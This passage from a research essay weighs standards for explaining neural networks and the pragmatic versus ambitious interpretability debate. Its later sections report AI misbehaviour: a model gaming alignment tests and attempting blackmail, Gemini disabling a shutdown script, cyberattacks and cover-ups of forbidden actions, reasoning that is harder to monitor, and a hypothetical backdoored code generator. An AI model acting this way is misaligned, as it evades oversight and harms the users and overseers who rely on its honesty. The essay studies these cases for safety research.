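- 4 bits for finding which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in four regions;
- 22 bits for the two close matches, because agreement to one part in 2,048 is as surprising as 11 correct calls.

The estimate is almost exact, so it leaves hardly any further surprise, and the total is about 40 bits. The network counts as fully understood if this total is no higher than the number of bits of selection that training applied to find it. Nobody measured that number here, but Hilton thinks 40 is plausible because training probably had to make the coefficients match closely.

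The next network has four neurons and 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. Even at this size, checking every region would be too much work to count as a good explanation, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to treat similar regions together. Their estimates are about as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation, and they believe they more or less fully understand the network.

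They have not managed this for a network with 16 neurons and 432 weights, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. They do know what some of its neurons do. One pair approximately follows the rules

r′ = r + s, s′ = max(0, x − r − s),

where x is the latest number. If the inputs are 3, 5 and 4, the pair (r, s) goes from (0, 3) to (3, 2) to (5, 0). The sum r + s is always the largest number so far, at least when some number has been positive. Three other neurons build on this pair to calculate the maximum with particular numbers left out.

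With more neurons of this kind, the researchers built a network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. But they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to the hand-built ones, and most of the remaining 11 have dense connections. They also could not account for the errors in their approximations. By the centre's standard the network remains unexplained, because nobody has used this knowledge to derive its accuracy as efficiently as sampling can measure it. Someone who wanted only a plausible algorithm with a few recognisable parts might have been satisfied.

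Readers have since made some progress. *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)* gives a formula, based on the two largest numbers so far, that accounts for 99.2 per cent of the variation in four neurons' activations. Another commenter found that the network never makes a mistake if all but the two largest inputs are zero, and that its state moves along a spiral that helps it keep track of positions. When asked to use this to estimate accuracy from the weights, the commenter worked out more of the calculation but did not post an estimate.

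### Wide networks with random weights

The centre has had more success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculated the average outputs of networks with random weights over random inputs.

The average activation of a neuron in the first layer is easy to calculate. Suppose the neuron computes max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sum inside also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation 5, so the neuron's average activation is 5/√(2π), or 1.99. Averaging over 100 random inputs instead would typically give an answer that is off by 0.3. In later layers, the values no longer follow a bell curve exactly, and neurons vary together. The method therefore carries forward the averages, the correlations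 between neurons and, for more precision, higher cumulants, which measure departures from a bell curve.

For networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers, the best versions had around 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, they had 10 to 100 times less. With eight, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. The team proved that at any fixed depth their method beats sampling once the network is wide enough, though the proof covers a simpler kind of neuron than the one in the experiments.

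The method also estimated the probabilities of rare events well. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would require, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error of less than 30 per cent. A sample of that size would usually contain no such event. The centre cares about this problem because a test on random inputs could easily miss a rare but catastrophic action.

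In 2026 the centre ran a public contest to improve these estimates. The first phase used networks with 32 layers, which are hard for the method. In *Predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry reports that carefully arranged sampling beat pure calculation. One team replaced every approximation in the standard calculation with the true value and found that, even with this change, it would have placed only about fifth. The second phase used wider and shallower networks, according to the AIcrowd announcement *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo reports reaching about tenth place in that phase with a version of the centre's method.

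Most of the late write-ups from the first phase report that AI agents ran the experiments under human direction, and one entrant never opened a code editor. The contest exposed a weakness in judging explanations by error and computation alone. Two teams found that multiplying the calculated answer by about 0.992 improved the score threefold, but nobody can explain why. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* therefore give less credit for finely tuned constants and opaque AI-written code. Surprise accounting would count such a constant against an explanation, whereas a comparison with sampling does not.

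### When is structure worth including?

By this standard, a part of the network belongs in an explanation if knowing about it makes the derivation shorter or more accurate. M's two records qualify because they cut the number of checks from millions to thousands, as does the symmetry in the rearrangement networks, which lets one run stand for 14,400. This gives us a reason to want a structural match, whether or not we feel that an explanation should resemble its subject.

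This reason is also limited, because the random networks contain no learned algorithm and the best account of them consists of averages and correlations. An explanation that meets the standard may still be unreadable to a person. Hilton describes the centre's approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability.

The evidence comes almost entirely from tiny trained networks and from random ones. The tasks have exact right answers and inputs that a formula can describe, unlike a chatbot's conversations. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues expect estimates for trained networks to need information about how training shaped the weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests treating a trained network as a random draw from a more structured set of possible networks. A description of that set would be a compressed account of the weights.

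In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, says that nobody can use the internal workings of GPT-5.6 to predict how often it will solve simple random maths problems. He thinks good explanations of such behaviour very likely exist, but sees a less than even chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

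Even a successful explanation of a network might not be small. According to a reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the hope for a network with a trillion weights is a single explanation with roughly a trillion numbers of its own. That explanation could be used to answer many questions about the network with little computation.

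## Does the standard depend on what the explanation is for?

An explanation with a trillion numbers might let a computer calculate how often a network fails, but an engineer could not read it to decide what to change. Since people want different things from explanations, there may be no single standard that every small model has to meet. In *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2020) defends a general version of this view, arguing that we should judge a scientific model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose.

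### Adequacy for a purpose

Scientists often say that observations confirm a model when its results fit them. Parker objects that most models contain assumptions everyone knew were false from the start, so it makes little sense to test whether the whole model is true. Talk of confirmation also encourages people to trust results that the model's past successes don't support. She would rather test a narrower claim, such as that forecasters can use a certain model to predict dangerous storm surges two days ahead.

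She defines two kinds of adequacy. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it then achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. A stopped clock is adequate in the first sense for someone who looks at the right moment, but it is not adequate for telling the time in general.

A type of use includes the users, their method and the circumstances, so a model can represent its target well and still be inadequate for that use. Its equations may be so complex that users can't find the explanation in them. A simplification in a forecasting model may amplify the usual errors in a forecast's starting measurements, although the model would work with better measurements. Conversely, a large error in one part of a model may do no harm if another part compensates for it. Parker concludes that evaluators often cannot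 judge a model one part at a time.

This counts against part-by-part matching as a general standard, but some purposes can still require it. Parker allows purposes that restrict how the user succeeds, such as predicting an event for roughly the right reasons. Someone with that purpose needs a model that takes account of the main factors behind the event, which is close to Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement.

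### Does every model pass?

One worry about this view is that any model is adequate for something. Parker mentions a very weak notion of adequacy that would invite this objection, since it requires only that someone could sometimes achieve the purpose by using the model in some way. Her own definition for types of use requires reliable success, and some models don't meet it. For example, a climate model with a "slab ocean", which leaves out the ocean's internal dynamics, is useless for finding out how those dynamics will change as greenhouse gases increase. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes a real case in which climate scientists gave some models less weight or excluded them when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other quantities.

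The worry is more serious if researchers can choose the purpose after seeing the results. Nguyen picks the best n-gram rule for each prediction once the network's answer is known, and that rule would then count as adequate for describing the answer. Fixing the purpose and scope in advance prevents this.

A purpose can also be too vague to test a model against. Parker points out that whether a model succeeds in explaining how a drug works depends on one's view of explanation. "Explain this network" has the same problem, because Hertz and the mechanists would disagree about what counts as success. Parker's view therefore doesn't settle their dispute until someone specifies what the explanation will be used for.

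Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses an example from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose can be a poor tool for evaluation when the people who produce data are not the people who use it. Similarly, a team that publishes descriptions of a million transcoder features cannot know whether readers will use them to look for ideas or to decide that a network is safe to release.

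### Must a simplified explanation mislead?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that some purposes rule out simplified explanations. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), she argues that a completely faithful explanation of a black box would equal the black box, so nobody would need the original, and that any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation is wrong in one case out of ten, a person affected by a decision can't tell whether it is wrong in their case.

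One of her examples is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores and concluded that the scores depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on age in a more complicated way than the simple model assumed, and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. For decisions like these, she recommends programs simple enough to read in the first place.

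Rudin's argument is too strong if "faithful" means only that the outputs agree. The procedure M gives the same answers as the hand-wired pairs network and is much simpler. Rudin could accept this, since we could then use M instead of the network. Her argument is most convincing for networks that no short program can replace, which seem to include every capable language model.

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), the philosopher Will Fleisher replies that an explanation can give understanding even if parts of it are false. He compares simplified explanations of networks to idealized models in science, which misrepresent their subjects but still help people understand them. The lattice gas, whose particles hop around a triangular grid, is one such model. Fleisher's reply removes an objection in principle, but it doesn't establish which simplified explanations of networks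 are good.

Emily Sullivan takes up that problem in *SIDEs* (2024). She agrees that falsehood alone does not make an explanation bad, and she proposes a framework for separating successful idealizations from deceptive ones. She applied it to leading explanation methods, including those that rank input features by importance, and found that they can fail as idealizations.

Whether a simplification misleads can depend on what the explanation is for. Transcoder graphs, for example, hold attention patterns fixed. This does little harm if we want to know what a layer did with the information it received, but it would mislead anyone who asked why the information arrived there.

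In *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (2020), Mazviita Chirimuuta examines research on the motor cortex and the visual system, where artificial networks predict more accurately than older, simpler models but give scientists less understanding of the brain. She argues that this trade-off makes more sense if understanding does not require literal truth. If she is right, the small model that best helps people think about a network may not be the one that best predicts it.

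### Forecasting ordinary behaviour

A company that wants to know how a network will handle its customers' usual requests needs only a small model whose outputs match the network's on such requests. The company can test this directly. If the model and the network agree on all of 3,000 randomly chosen requests, the company can be 95 per cent confident that they disagree on fewer than one request in 1,000, as long as future requests come from the same population.

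A model used only to predict a network's behavior on familiar kinds of input need not have parts that correspond to anything inside the network. Wurgaft's formula for learning from prompts is adequate for the small transformers it covers, as are scaling laws for predicting average error. Knowing something about the network's internal workings becomes useful when people start giving it new kinds of input.

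### Editing or steering a network

A small model used for steering must predict what a particular intervention will do. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case in which very little knowledge of the network's workings was enough. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team derived a direction in the model's activations from one pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran. This partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

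The team could use the direction to repair the test even though its understanding of what was going on inside the model was highly incomplete. But an intervention can have side effects, and Google DeepMind's researchers consider it a core difficulty to check that a change in behaviour isn't just a side effect. Several other directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but, unlike the successful one, did not lead it to attempt blackmail. Those directions were good enough for controlling what the model wrote about tests, but not for finding out how it would behave outside them.

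By this standard, even a parasite feature can be useful. The false carry record in Llama is a bad account of how the network adds, but someone who only wants to change its answers could use it. Deletion is more demanding, because the network may hold the same information in several places or use one part to compensate for the loss of another. Knowing some of the network's structure also helps in choosing where to intervene. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a preliminary finding that a feature's connections to later parts of a network predict whether it will steer the network's behaviour.

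### Finding a hidden disposition

Suppose a network writes computer programs for customers. Its programs are safe unless a request mentions a certain ministry, in which case it adds a security flaw. One request in 1,000 does so. Here are two small models of it:

- the network always writes safe programs;
- the network adds a flaw to any program for a government office.

Out of a million requests, 21,000 come from government offices, including all 1,000 that mention the ministry. The first model is wrong about those 1,000, so it is right 99.9 per cent of the time. The second is wrong about the other 20,000 government requests, so it is right 98 per cent of the time.

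The first model predicts more accurately, but it is useless to an auditor looking for a hidden disposition, because every case it gets wrong is one the auditor wants to find. It doesn't show where those cases are, so an auditor who tries requests at random will need about 1,000 attempts on average to find one. An auditor who uses the second model and tries only government requests will need about 21.

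Ordinary testing could easily miss the first model's failure. A random sample of 500 requests has a 61 per cent chance of containing none that mention the ministry, in which case the model would score 100 per cent. If the trigger were a secret password instead, no practical number of random tests would reveal the failure.

Parker discusses a similar problem with models of accidents. Scientists want to know whether a model of a nuclear reactor leak is adequate before a leak happens. They can test the model on other materials in other places, but success there is weak evidence if the land around the reactor is more complicated.

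For networks, the usual indirect test is an auditing game. One team trains a hidden goal into a network, and another team that doesn't know the goal tries to find it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report that AI agents given their tool, which describes activations in words, were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without it. As with the reactor, the result applies to goals that arise by accident only if they resemble those that researchers plant.

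testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes a related point about recent evidence that most neurons are readable. What this evidence is worth depends on which texts the researchers used, since people turned to interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour that nobody has yet seen. The post proposes testing the descriptions of neurons on nonsense, on malicious prompts and on patterns that a network has to learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests a simple minimum, that an explanation should tell us more about what the network will do than reading the prompt does.

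Finding a disposition is much easier than showing that there isn't one. The auditor needed only a lead to find the flaw, and that lead could be wrong about 20,000 requests. To rule out every such flaw, an auditor would have to show that nothing the small model omits could produce one. A structural match matters most for this purpose, and it would have to cover the whole network, including any parts that are inactive on ordinary inputs.

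### Foreseeing the effect of further training

Two networks can agree on every input and still respond differently to the same training. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and training adjusts both numbers to bring ab closer to a target s. In one network, a and b are both 1. In another, a is 10 and b is 0.1. Each gives back exactly the number it receives. If training reduces (s − ab)²/2 in tiny steps, the product ab changes at the rate

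(a² + b²)(s − ab).

The first factor is 2 for one network and about 100 for the other, so the second network starts learning 50 times faster. "The output equals the input" perfectly predicts both networks' current outputs, but it can't predict this difference in learning speed.

A small model can do better without a complete account of the weights. Adding one number, a² − b², is enough. It stays constant during this kind of training, and together with ab it determines the speed of learning at every moment. But this number comes from inside the network, and no test of the outputs would reveal it.

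Nobody knows the equivalent numbers for a language model, but researchers can sometimes influence how training changes one. In a project supervised by Google DeepMind researchers, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to stop a network from learning a misleading cue that was present in every training example, without changing the examples. After several failed attempts, they found a method that worked. During training, they removed the directions in the network's activations that corresponded to unwanted concepts. The method could prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a network on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. They had to know which concepts the training might draw on, but not how the rest of the network worked.

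### Pragmatic and ambitious research

Laboratories must choose which of these purposes to pursue. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from attempting to reverse-engineer networks completely to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now picks a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and looks for a measurable proxy task on current networks. It tries the simplest methods first and develops new ones only if those fail.

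The team gives several reasons for the new approach, and now thinks the strongest is that it seems to have an impact. The team was also disappointed with the results of the ambitious work, including its own. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few active units, but came to think it couldn't say what a lower error meant or how low it had to be. It learned more from testing the autoencoders on tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built from sparse features to work better on unfamiliar inputs, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were still useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for. Another reason is that current models show behaviour worth studying that earlier models did not, such as recognising tests.

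One of the team's own cases involved no access to activations. While working through maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after being told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and guessed that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Their small model was that one-sentence guess, and it correctly predicted the effect of changing the prompt.

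Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older aim of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, writing in a personal capacity. He compares pragmatic work to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which may mislead the programmer, whereas a proper debugger shows at once how many assumptions were wrong. He thinks full understanding would help most when outward behaviour cannot distinguish between two hypotheses, such as whether or not a model is scheming. He also thinks it is more likely to carry over to future AI systems, because someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

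Gao also disputes that ambitious work lacks a way to measure progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it did this by training new models designed to be readable, and he only expects the method to extend to existing ones. He concedes that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding he and his colleagues can think of.

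A commenter on Gao's post doubts that the aim is attainable even in principle, because AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold in mind. Looking up the relevant details for each question doesn't solve the problem, since the answer is certain only if nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. In the commenter's view, anyone who settles for more reliable answers instead of certain ones is already a pragmatist. The Alignment Research Center's difficulty with a network of 432 weights gives this pessimism some support, though the Center's standard is unusually strict.

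The two sides disagree less about what should happen than the titles of their posts suggest. Google DeepMind's team calls reverse-engineering one bet among several and wants it to continue, and the commenter wants most of the ambitious projects to continue too. Another commenter gives a practical reason to keep both approaches. If developers train a network until a simple detector no longer detects problems, they may teach the network to hide them, and a deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

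Work from the past few months has somewhat encouraged the ambitious side. Cammarata thinks the outlook for explaining networks mechanistically may be far better than he had feared, and proposes that AI agents run many experiments directly on neurons and circuits. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in this work while his company was discussing buying or partnering with Goodfire, Cammarata's employer.

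Anthropic's interpretability team has also turned to more practical work, and now favours research likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says one reason is that the company needs to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

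He also expects outputs and written reasoning to reveal less as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, the method that worked on Gemini's resistance to shutdown will become less dependable, and even people with purely practical aims will have more reason to look inside the models.

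Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A tool can be adequate as an additional check before it is adequate on its own. Suppose a monitor catches half of all misbehaviour. If other checks miss one case in ten, adding the monitor reduces the share missed to one in 20, provided that it doesn't tend to miss the same cases as they do.
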